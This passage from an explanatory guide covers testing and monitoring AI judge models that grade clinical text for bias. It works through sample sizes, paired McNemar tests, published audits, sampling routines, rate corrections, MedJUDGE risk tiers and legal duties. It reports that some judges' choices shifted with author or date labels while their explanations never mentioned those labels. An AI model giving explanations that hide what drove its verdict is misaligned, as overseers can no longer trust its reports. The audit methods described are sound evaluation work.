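| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 2% or more | 149 | 236 |

If 3% of ordinary answers are biased, a hospital would have to label nearly 2,000 of them to collect 59 biased ones. A set enriched with biased answers needs far fewer labels, but the limits then apply only to biased answers like the ones in it.

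Many published tests are smaller than this. Judge B's 18 catches out of 30 are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 42% to 75%. Ansari and colleagues had between 20 and 30 biased responses from each writing model, so the variation in GPT-4o's measured sensitivity, from 53% to 65%, could be due to chance. If the German nursing set did contain five stigmatizing summaries, a judge that caught all five could still have a true miss rate of 45%.

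The numbers also apply to each kind of bias separately. A set of 60 examples has only 12 of each kind if it is divided equally among false physiology, stereotypes, exclusion, stigmatizing wording and advice that assumes patients have certain resources. A judge that caught all 12 stereotypes could still miss 22% of stereotypes in general.

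## Testing whether patients are treated unequally

A judge that reads one reply at a time can't tell whether a model sends married women with a fever to the health centre today but asks unmarried women with a fever to wait. A paired test can reveal this pattern, but a better rubric or a stronger judge won't, because in a borderline case either reply could deserve full marks.

### The paired test, step by step

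1. Write a case with all the clinical facts needed to choose between the possible recommendations.
2. Copy it and change only the patient's identity, for example from "married" to "unmarried".
3. Put each version to the model in a separate conversation, with the same instructions and settings.
4. Record each recommendation in a category chosen beforehand, such as whether the reply advises urgent referral.
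5. Compare the two recommendations for each case, and count the pairs of each kind.

Here are invented results for 400 cases.

| | Unmarried: urgent referral | Unmarried: no urgent referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married: urgent referral | 220 | 28 | 248 |
| Married: no urgent referral | 12 | 140 | 152 |
| Total | 232 | 168 | 400 |

The model advises urgent referral for 62% of the married women and 58% of the unmarried women. In 360 pairs it gives both women the same advice, and those pairs contain no information about which woman it favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 40. If marital status made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, giving about 20 of each kind. With b = 28 and c = 12, the test statistic is

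(b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 40 = 6.4.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1% of the time (p = 0.011). An exact calculation, which is safer with so few differing pairs, gives p = 0.017. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap is 0.9 to 7.1 points.

Someone who compared 248 out of 400 with 232 out of 400 as if these were 800 unrelated patients would get a p-value of 0.25 and probably conclude that nothing was wrong. Most of the variation in the replies comes from differences between cases, and pairing removes it.

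A model can also change its advice when nothing in the case has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which rerunning an identical prompt changed a clinical AI agent's action 2.5% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. The 10% of pairs that differ in the example could therefore all be random variation. But random changes should go in both directions about equally, so the evidence of unequal treatment is the split of 28 to 12, not the total of 40. To measure this background rate, a hospital should run one version of each case twice. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reduces the noise by running each version five times and counting a difference only if the majority answer changes.

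Repeated answers can't replace additional cases, however. With six cases, a two-sided test on the case averages can't give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031, no matter how often the model answers each one. If 10% of pairs differ, a hospital needs about 490 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap, and nearly 2,000 for a 2-point gap. Testing several identities requires still more cases. If marital status were one of seven comparisons, a standard correction would multiply its p-value of 0.011 by seven, to about 0.08, which would no longer count as significant.

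The test doesn't show which woman received the wrong advice. The model may be sending married women to the health centre unnecessarily, or keeping unmarried women at home when they need care. Clinicians have to read the 40 differing pairs to find out.

### When a difference is justified

Some patient traits should change the advice. A 24-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, while a man with the same pain does not. Clinicians should decide which traits matter in each case before the model runs, because it is easy to think of a medical reason for a difference afterwards. Raters using EquityMedQA's paired rubric likewise first said whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the FairMedQA dataset, originally called *AMQA*, from 1,273 US medical licensing questions. They removed those in which race or sex could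 affect the diagnosis, along with questions that had no patient or needed an image, and kept 801.

A trait can also justify different wording without justifying different care. In *The Biased Oracle*, Claude's explanations of diagnoses averaged a US reading grade of 6.8 for patients with a high school education or less and 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. Simpler sentences help the first group, as long as the explanation still includes the same advice on when to seek help.

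Unequal treatment is harder to identify when a disease is more common in one group. A doctor may properly consider the disease sooner in that group, but models can exaggerate the difference. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of US patients, covering 18 conditions. For the median condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. The researchers also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 descriptions and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. The models may not make the same mistake in diagnosis, which is a different task from inventing patients. Still, before a hospital accepts prevalence as the reason for a gap between groups, it should check that the gap is in proportion to the real figures.

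### What recent audits found

In the United States, clinicians give Black patients less treatment for pain than white patients, and a model trained on clinicians' writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested this in November 2026. Their larger study covered 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models. Some ran with reasoning both on and off, which made 24 configurations. The researchers used 50 cases that a clinical expert had written for an earlier project and six that they had drafted with an AI model's help. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, with identity either stated or suggested by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment.

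None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence that any differences in pain ratings are tiny is good, because on the 50 expert-written cases Young and Matthews could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. Their evidence on opioids is weaker. In 9 of the 238 comparisons of whether the model offered an opioid, they could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

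Six differences were significant under a less strict correction that treated each model separately, and the paper says all six "favoured" Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men, though more opioid treatment isn't always better care.

The audit also shows how a paired test can go wrong. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their replies. These cases could hardly have revealed bias, because the models weren't assessing the pain themselves. Individual names can also distort the results. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged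 only 0.01 points higher than those for the other name, Todd Walsh. Had they used only one name per group, the researchers could have mistaken a reaction to "Greg Baker" for a racial difference.

This null result covers only short cases, one set of instructions and brief structured replies. The same models might behave differently with long notes or free text. The choice of model mattered far more here than the patient's identity. The share of replies recommending the high opioid dose for the white man ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Even two installations of the same Gemma model differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose, so a hospital has to test the version it runs.

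*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* also found no significant effect of the patient's identity, using 300 pairs of exam questions that differed in gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity. GPT-4o Mini got 69% to 71% of the original questions right and did similarly on the altered ones. Access to textbooks raised its accuracy without creating a gap between groups. But the study used a test for unpaired groups, which at this sample size would usually miss a gap smaller than about 10 points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, could detect a gap about half that size if the model got only one of the two questions right in 10% of pairs.

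#### Why FairMedQA found large gaps

Xiao and colleagues made six versions of each of their 801 questions, contrasting white with Black, male with female, and high-income with low-income patients. This gave them 4,806 altered questions, or 2,403 matched pairs. In their first test, all five models answered questions about the privileged groups correctly more often, with gaps ranging from over 10 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to more than 28. The later FairMedQA results, which Young and Matthews cite, cover twelve models and show gaps of 3 to 19 points.

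These results conflict with the pain audit less than they seem to, because the datasets change different things. Two language models wrote extra background about each patient to provoke bias. If a version did not change GPT-4o-mini's answer, the models could revise it up to twice. The table compares the accuracy gaps with those from an earlier dataset that changed only the identity label.

| Model and comparison | Label only | With added background |
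|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, male and female | 1.5 points | 14.1 points |
| GPT-4o, white and Black | 4.2 points | 18.7 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, male and female | 0.5 points | 16.9 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, white and Black | 1.1 points | 20.1 points |

Human reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked that the background didn't change the medical facts of the case. A good doctor should therefore give the same answer with or without it, so the gaps show a real weakness. But Xiao and colleagues selected for wording that misleads models, so their figures don't estimate how often an ordinary referral letter would mislead one. They also don't separate the effect of describing a patient as poor or Black from the effect of adding a distracting paragraph. A control version with equally long but socially neutral background would help separate the two.

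The finding in *Beyond Accuracy* that 20.3% of answers changed needs similar caution. The study compared each version of a question that stated an identity with one that stated none, so a change doesn't mean that two patients received different answers. When a question gave no age, the added phrase made the patient 45, even if the case concerned a newborn. The figure also includes the models' ordinary variation, and the paper calls the method a stress test.

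Race and sex may not be the most important traits to test. Young and Matthews describe an emergency triage audit in which a psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. This fits the finding that stigmatizing wording in notes affected treatment choices more than race or gender did. A hospital that only swapped "Black" for "white" in a simple case could approve a model that treats homeless patients badly.

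### When a judge records the recommendations

Young and Matthews had their models fill in fixed fields, so they didn't need a judge. Ordinary replies are free text, so a clinician or a judge model has to read all 800 replies in the 400-pair example and record whether each advises urgent referral. At the prices in the Rwandan study, that would cost about $7,300 with clinicians and $98 with the most expensive judge.

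The judge's mistakes can hide a real difference. Suppose the judge records the wrong recommendation for 5% of replies, whoever the patient is. On average, about 34 of the 360 matching pairs will appear to differ, half in each direction. The split of 28 to 12 becomes roughly 42 to 28, McNemar's statistic falls from 6.4 to 2.9, and the p-value rises to 0.09, so the difference is no longer significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

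If the judge's mistakes depend on the patient, the test can show a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose the model gives both women the same advice in every pair and recommends urgent referral in 240 of the pairs. If the judge overlooks 5% of the referrals for unmarried women and none of the others, 12 pairs will appear to differ, all in the same direction. The statistic is then 12 and the p-value is below 0.001.

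Judges can disagree far more than this. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) simulated mental health patients with different races, genders and writing styles. Three models wrote about 29,000 answers. Three small judges, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinic, or using a resource such as a laboratory test or a specialist. The judges' average kappa was 0.118, barely better than chance. The table gives their agreement on two of the three categories.

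| Judges | Manage at home: agreement | Kappa | Test or specialist: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Llama and Qwen | 25% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.00 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79% | 0.48 | 96% | 0.38 |

Agreement on tests and specialists looks excellent only because all three judges nearly always recorded "no". Llama recorded nearly every answer as advising both home management and a clinic visit, so comparing patients using those records would show almost no differences, even if the answering model had treated them unequally.

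Two judges also gave opposite results for the same answers. OLMo recorded more advice to visit a clinic when the patient's message lacked detail, while Qwen recorded less. Both differences were statistically significant, but this shows only that each judge's records differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The difference may come from the judge rather than the answers.

Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in the recorded recommendations by race or gender. The number of false statements and omissions that judges reported did differ, but only for some pairings of answering model and judge. The study had no clinicians' labels, so it can't establish which pairings were right. The researchers had also removed sets of answers that were too similar, so the remaining answers would exaggerate how much a patient's identity changes the advice.

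Larger judges can also disagree about whether patients are treated unequally. In *The Biased Oracle*, GPT-4o's ratings suggested that the explanations were warmer for children and older adults (about 2.8 to 3.0 out of 3) than for middle-aged patients (about 2.1 to 2.6), but Claude 3.7's ratings showed no significant age difference. With only one judge, a team's conclusion about age bias would have depended on which model it used. Two good judges should agree more easily on whether a reply recommends urgent referral, which is less subjective than empathy.

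A judge's accuracy may also depend on how the answer is written. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether French medical answers had the same meaning as reference answers. The judges' agreement with experts varied substantially depending on which model had written the answer. If a model writes more simply for less educated patients, a judge could make more mistakes for one group than for the other. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the judge's records separately for each group, including pairs the judge recorded as identical, because it may have missed differences in them.

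### Changing the identity the judge sees

A hospital can run the paired test on the judge itself by keeping the answer fixed and changing the identity of the patient or the author. If the score changes, the label is affecting the judge's score. When the label describes the patient, clinicians first have to confirm that the answer suits both versions of the patient. Scoring 400 answers twice would cost the same $98.

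In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, by swapping the labels on texts while leaving the texts unchanged. The judges chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question or two pieces of creative writing. The labels described the author's gender, ethnicity, age and education, and the text's date and source.

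Education and date labels had strong effects. GPT-4o chose the first of two general-knowledge answers 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. The judges also favoured text labelled "human" over text labelled "LLM", so any preference they have for AI-written prose doesn't extend to text labelled as AI-written.

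A judge's task is to grade the text, although one that can't check an answer might reasonably trust an educated author more or prefer recent medical advice. In a clinic, a judge that favours educated authors could mark down a community health worker's correct advice because of who gave it, and its explanation probably wouldn't reveal this. On the general-knowledge answers, four of the six judges never mentioned the date in their explanations. The other two, Gemma and Qwen, mentioned it about half the time, and the date still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Reading a judge's explanations therefore can't replace testing it with swapped labels. The simplest protection is to remove the author's details before judging.

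*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* found no such effect from gender labels. GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Haiku graded exam answers credited to a "female doctor" or a "male doctor", and the results did not differ significantly between the two. Every judge was better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, by about 9 percentage points for Claude and more than 40 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama, so these judges would wrongly reject many correct answers from doctors of either gender.

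Hiring research has produced a similar result. *Invisible Filters* (2025) changed the names on Indian job interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, region or caste. Region and caste had no significant effect on four models' scores, and two small gender effects disappeared in follow-up comparisons. The absence of a clear effect is more surprising for interviews, which are open to interpretation, than for exam answers, which are either right or wrong and leave little room for a label to matter.

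A judge can pass all these tests and still apply one group's standards to everyone. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared open-weight judges with human raters from different backgrounds. When the prompt didn't specify whose view to take, every judge trained to follow instructions agreed more with white raters than with Black or Asian raters, and more with college-educated raters than with less educated ones. Swapping the patient's identity wouldn't expose this, because the judge could overlook a phrase that mainly Black patients find insulting and give both versions the same score.

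### Dialect and language

Patients also reveal their identity through the way they write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, on texts in African American Language and versions of them in mainstream American English. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on the African American Language texts, and they often preferred the mainstream version. Reward models do much the same job as judges, but the texts were not clinical. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias is stronger when a model compares texts directly. A judge that passes a pointwise dialect test may therefore still be biased in pairwise choices, which need a separate test.

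Dialect can also affect the model that answers the patient. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the questions were written in a non-standard dialect of English. On one general-knowledge test, accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly in standard English fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when those questions were reworded in Singaporean or African American English. Part of that fall would occur with any rewording, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Rewording the same questions within standard English would show how large that part is.

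The Kinyarwanda and English answers in the Rwandan study were not paired. In a paired test of language, bilingual clinicians would translate one set of answers and confirm that the medical advice was unchanged, and the judge would then score both versions. To test dialect, people who speak it should write the patient's message, since an automatic rewrite may caricature the dialect or omit a symptom.

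## Dividing the work between judge and clinicians

A hospital with few staff should leave a criterion to the judge only if the judge has matched clinicians on it in similar texts and an occasional mistake would do little harm. Clinicians should assess the criteria on which judges have done badly and those for which nobody has measured what the judge misses. The table applies this rule to published results, including the figures for individual criteria in the German audit by Pakull and colleagues.

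| What to check | How judges did | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised text | Every judge met the human benchmark on German nursing summaries | Judge |
| Support in the patient's record | VeriFact matched clinicians on 92.7% of sentences | Judge, with a clinician reading what it flags |
| Conciseness | Every judge met the benchmark on nursing summaries and missed it on report summaries | Judge, but only after a local test |
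| Accuracy and citation of sources | Agreement with experts on nursing summaries was 0.45 to 0.68 for accuracy and 0.51 to 0.71 for citation | Clinician |
| Errors that could harm a patient | German judges caught between 13% and 90% | Clinician, with the judge as an extra alarm |
| Biased content | Judges in Rwanda reported almost none | Local clinicians and patients |
| Unequal treatment | A single reply doesn't reveal it | Clinicians, using paired tests |

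Published figures can't replace testing a judge on each type of document it will score. For conciseness, the German judges' scores differed from the experts' by 0.31 to 0.65 points on average for nursing summaries and by 1.05 to 1.40 points for radiology report summaries. A hospital that had tested its judge only on nursing notes would have trusted it too much on radiology reports.

The judge can still look for the faults in the lower rows. If it flags a stereotype, a clinician should read the answer. But a lack of flags is little evidence that the answers are unbiased.

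### A monthly routine

1. The judge grades every output on the criteria left to it and answers separate yes-or-no questions about bias.
2. A program puts the flagged outputs in a queue for a named clinician.
3. The program adds a random sample of unflagged outputs to the same queue, without showing which are which.
4. The clinician gives a verdict on each output, then sees the judge's verdict and the words it quoted.
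5. Someone counts the faults the judge missed and the false alarms it raised.

Hiding the judge's verdict at first matters because a clinician who knows that an output passed may read it less carefully.

When a clinician confirms a fault, the hospital should first contact anyone who may already have acted on the advice, then correct the output. It should also search other outputs for the same fault. If one letter calls a patient "non-compliant", others probably do too, and changing the writing model's instructions may prevent more cases than correcting letters one by one.

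A judge can flag more answers than the staff can read. Judge B, the hypothetical judge that catches 60% of biased answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, would flag 1,150 of 10,000 answers a month if 3% were biased, and 970 of those would be false alarms. Reading all 1,150 would cost about $10,500 at the Rwandan fee. The staff could instead read the flagged answers that the judge rates as severe and a random share of the rest.

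The judge's flags also have to reach someone. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the judge built into an AI system that takes food and drink orders. The system's automatic check failed none of 100 test conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. But its rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The notes had no effect because the developers had connected the automatic check to crashes and fixed rules, not to the judge's scores.

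The paper doesn't report how many of the 125 notes were correct, and ordering coffee is very different from medical care. But a hospital could easily make the same mistake, for example by collecting the judge's justifications but displaying only the average scores.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge did worst on faults that depended on earlier parts of a conversation. Williams and colleagues, who tested judges only on single answers, give a more serious example. A list of nearby tall bridges looks harmless unless the reader knows that the person asking has just lost their job. For chat tools, the judge and the clinician should both see the whole conversation.

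### Finding what the judge missed

Clinicians who read only the flagged outputs can learn how many of the judge's flags are right, but not how many faults it missed. If 3% of 10,000 answers are biased, judge B passes 8,850 answers, 120 of them biased. Judge A passes all 10,000, including the 300 biased ones, so the clinicians have no flagged answers to review.

Clinicians can find some of these misses by reading a random sample of unflagged answers. If a clinician reads 100 of the answers that judge A passed, the chance of finding no biased ones is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 300 answers, that chance falls to about 1 in 9,000, and the clinician would find nine biased answers on average. At the Rwandan fee, 300 readings cost about $2,750.

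Nine biased answers in 300 give an estimated rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the judge's report of no bias is wrong. If the clinician finds none in 300, the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 100 biased answers a month.

These calculations assume that the clinician recognises every biased answer. If she recognises only half, the chance that she finds none in 100 readings rises from 5% to 22%. Careful readers do miss faults. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering system's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. It would help to have a second person read part of the sample, preferably someone from one of the patient groups the hospital serves.

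A small group of patients may need its own sample. If one answer in ten concerns speakers of a minority language, a sample of 300 includes only about 30 answers about them. Even if 3% of all answers about this group are biased, there is a 40% chance that the sample contains none of the biased ones. The hospital can read more answers about this group, as long as it gives each of them less weight when it calculates the overall rate of bias.

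Reading both flagged and unflagged answers lets clinicians estimate the judge's sensitivity in daily use. Suppose a clinician reads all of judge B's flags and confirms 180, then finds four biased answers in a sample of 300 unflagged ones. At that rate, the 8,850 unflagged answers would include about 118 misses, so the judge caught 180 of about 298 biased answers, or 60%. But with only four misses in the sample, the true sensitivity could be from about 38% to 85%. Pooling several months of samples narrows this range, provided neither the judge nor the writing model has changed.

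If the clinician has time to read only 300 answers a month, reading flagged answers finds bias faster. With judge B, 300 flagged answers would include about 47 biased ones, and 300 unflagged answers about four. A reasonable compromise is to read 200 flagged and 100 unflagged answers a month, which gives an unflagged sample of 300 every quarter. If the judge flags nothing, the clinician should choose all 300 answers at random.

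### Correcting the judge's reported rate

The share of outputs a judge flags is not the share that are faulty, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

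Judge B reports bias in 11.5% of answers. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the true rate is

(0.115 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%.

When faults are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 89% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 1.0%, and at 91% it would be 4.9%. Even a test with 970 sound answers estimates a specificity of 90% only to within about two percentage points.

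The correction fails for judge A, which has a reported rate of 0, a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, because the formula gives 0/0. Any true rate would have produced the same reported rate, so we can't infer from it how much bias there is. Assuming that such a judge has some sensitivity doesn't help. As Zhang and colleagues show, a reported rate of zero then gives a corrected rate of zero or less, however much bias people have found.

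#### When counting is better

Because the correction needs human labels anyway, a hospital could simply count the biased answers in a random labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the precision of the two methods. The table applies its formula to 300 randomly chosen answers, 3% of them biased, assuming that the judge has also graded a very large number of others. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate.

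| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Count the biased answers among the 300 | 1.0 percentage points |
| Correct judge B's rate (sensitivity 60%, specificity 90%) | 3.5 points |
| Correct a better judge's rate (sensitivity 90%, specificity 99%) | 0.7 points |

The hospital would get a much better estimate by ignoring judge B. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on general chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough to beat counting, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another general benchmark.

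#### Combining a few labels with many scores

Newer methods use human labels to correct the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The simplest version of prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate for all answers and adds the clinicians' rate minus the judge's rate in the labelled sample. If judge B flags 11.5% of all answers and 12% of the labelled sample, and clinicians find 3% of that sample biased, the estimate is 11.5 + (3 − 12), or 2.5%.

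This method works even if the judge never flags anything, because the estimate is then the clinicians' own rate. Chen and colleagues found it more precise than the 1978 correction. With judge B and 300 labels, however, the method's standard error would be 1.8 points, which is still larger than the standard error from counting.

A refined version, called PPI++, chooses the weight on the judge's verdicts that makes the estimate most precise. For judge B, that weight is about 0.14, and it improves precision as much as about 20 extra human labels, which would cost about $200. That is far less than the $1,220 it costs to judge 10,000 answers with the most expensive Rwandan judge. A hospital that only wants to know how common bias is should therefore spend the money on more human labels. Judge B is worth paying for only if the hospital uses its flags to find and correct individual answers.

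Prediction-powered inference also needs a labelled sample drawn at random from ordinary outputs. Lee and colleagues show that it can give wrong estimates if faults are more common in the labelled set than in the outputs being studied, so a set enriched with biased answers is unsuitable. The 1978 correction can use an enriched set, but only if the judge detects bias in those examples as reliably as it detects ordinary bias.

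### Keeping the judge under control

A judge may change within months of passing its test. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that companies often update their models without telling users. Unless the hospital runs an open-weight model itself, it should choose a fixed version if the company offers one. Either way, it should record the version, the full instructions and the settings.

After any change to the judge or its instructions, the hospital can rerun the judge on outputs that clinicians have already labelled, which costs about $61 for 500 outputs. Changing the model that writes the outputs costs more, because the hospital then needs new labels.

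*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why a judge needs to be checked against new labels when the model it assesses changes. Judges assessed two models' answers to biology exam questions. Fiedler measured the judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. A hospital that had tested this judge on Qwen's answers and then switched to Gemma would have kept using a judge whose verdicts now carried little information. The 1978 correction divides by this same number, so a small value also makes corrected rates unstable.

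#### Planted examples

Between full tests, the hospital can mix answers that local raters have confirmed as biased into the outputs the judge sees, while making sure that none can reach a patient. Judging sixty planted answers a month costs about $7. The planted answers also test the rest of the system, because each one the judge flags should appear in the clinician's queue. In the ordering system, such a test would have shown that no one received the judge's notes. Staff should know that some of the answers they read are planted, and the hospital should replace the planted answers from time to time so that nobody tunes the judge to the old ones.

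Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend an alert when results on fixed cases move more than 5% from their baseline. With a small set, this would cause many false alarms. Suppose a judge changes 8% of its verdicts at random between runs, about as often as the German judges did on patient letters. In about one check in five, it would catch at least two more or two fewer of 20 planted answers, a change of at least 10 percentage points. The hospital should first run the planted set several times to learn how much the results normally vary.

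#### Logs and comparisons between judges

For every output, the log should record the versions of both models, the judge's verdict and the words it quoted. If a clinician read the output, the log should also record the clinician's verdict and what happened next. Where the law allows, it should include the patient's language and other relevant traits, so that the hospital can see whether the judge misses more errors for some patients than for others. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a rise in flags came from worse answers or a changed judge.

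According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's guidance suggests running at least two models on the same output to notice when a judge deteriorates. This is a simple way to detect a change in one model, but it won't reveal a fault that both share, such as the Rwandan judges' failure to report bias. The guidance also recommends having each evaluator score a single criterion, so bias would be judged in a separate call.

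### The MedJUDGE risk tiers

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE, which sets stricter requirements as the risk to patients rises.

| Tier | Effect on care | Example | Experts who check the judge | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None directly | Research or teaching | A panel at one site | 30% |
| B | Indirect, and a person must verify the output | Record summaries for a clinician to review | Specialists from several sites | 10% |
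| C | Direct | Triage or medication alerts | Specialists from several institutions, with the results replicated | 5% |

Every judge has to pass tests for the effects of text order, scoring scale and length. Tiers B and C also require tests of whether the judge's scores change with the patient's race, gender or income, and recommend using judges from several model families. Tier C adds an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

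The tiers are useful because choosing one requires a hospital to work out who will read an output before it affects a patient. The judge belongs in tier B if a physician checks every summary against the record. It belongs in tier C if a health worker receives an answer about whether to refer a feverish pregnant woman and nobody else reads it first. MedJUDGE also counts any filter that blocks or ranks clinical text as a judge, even if the supplier calls it something else, so a small hospital may find that it already has several.

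The error limits are much less useful for rare faults. If 3% of answers are biased, judge A, which catches no bias, is wrong about only 3% of all answers and meets even the tier C limit. Judge B is wrong about 10.9% and fails the tier B limit. Judge A would also pass the tests for order, scale, length and patient identity, because it gives everything the same score. MedJUDGE requires a test on cases with known errors, which would expose judge A only if those cases include biased content. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call their limits preliminary. A hospital should add a minimum sensitivity for each serious fault.

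MedJUDGE also calls for a formal review when people override more than 15% of the judge's decisions. If the hospital counts only decisions on flagged answers, judge B would trigger a review at once because 84% of its bias flags are wrong, while judge A would never trigger one.

Most small hospitals can't meet the staffing requirements. A 20-bed hospital can't assemble specialists from several sites, and few hospitals that size could pay for an outside audit. They could share the work with others that use the same writing model and judge for similar patients. If five such hospitals each read 60 random outputs a month, they have a combined sample of 300, at a cost of about $550 per hospital. They could also share labelled examples and paired tests. A hospital that can't arrange this should use its judge only where a clinician reads every output anyway.

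### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

US federal rules on disclosure and discrimination loosened in 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, makers of certified record systems had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its known risks and how they had validated it. A new rule, HTI-5, eliminates these "model cards", Pennic reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers another 2026 rule, which stops the health department from treating a neutral policy's unequal effects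 as discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin. The most direct duty on hospitals came from a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. From May 2025, it required hospitals receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. After this year's changes, hospitals should confirm that this duty is still in force.

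The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and hospitals that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028, so a hospital should check which date now applies. A judge that only grades text for internal quality control may not count as a medical device, but one that controls which advice reaches a patient is more likely to.
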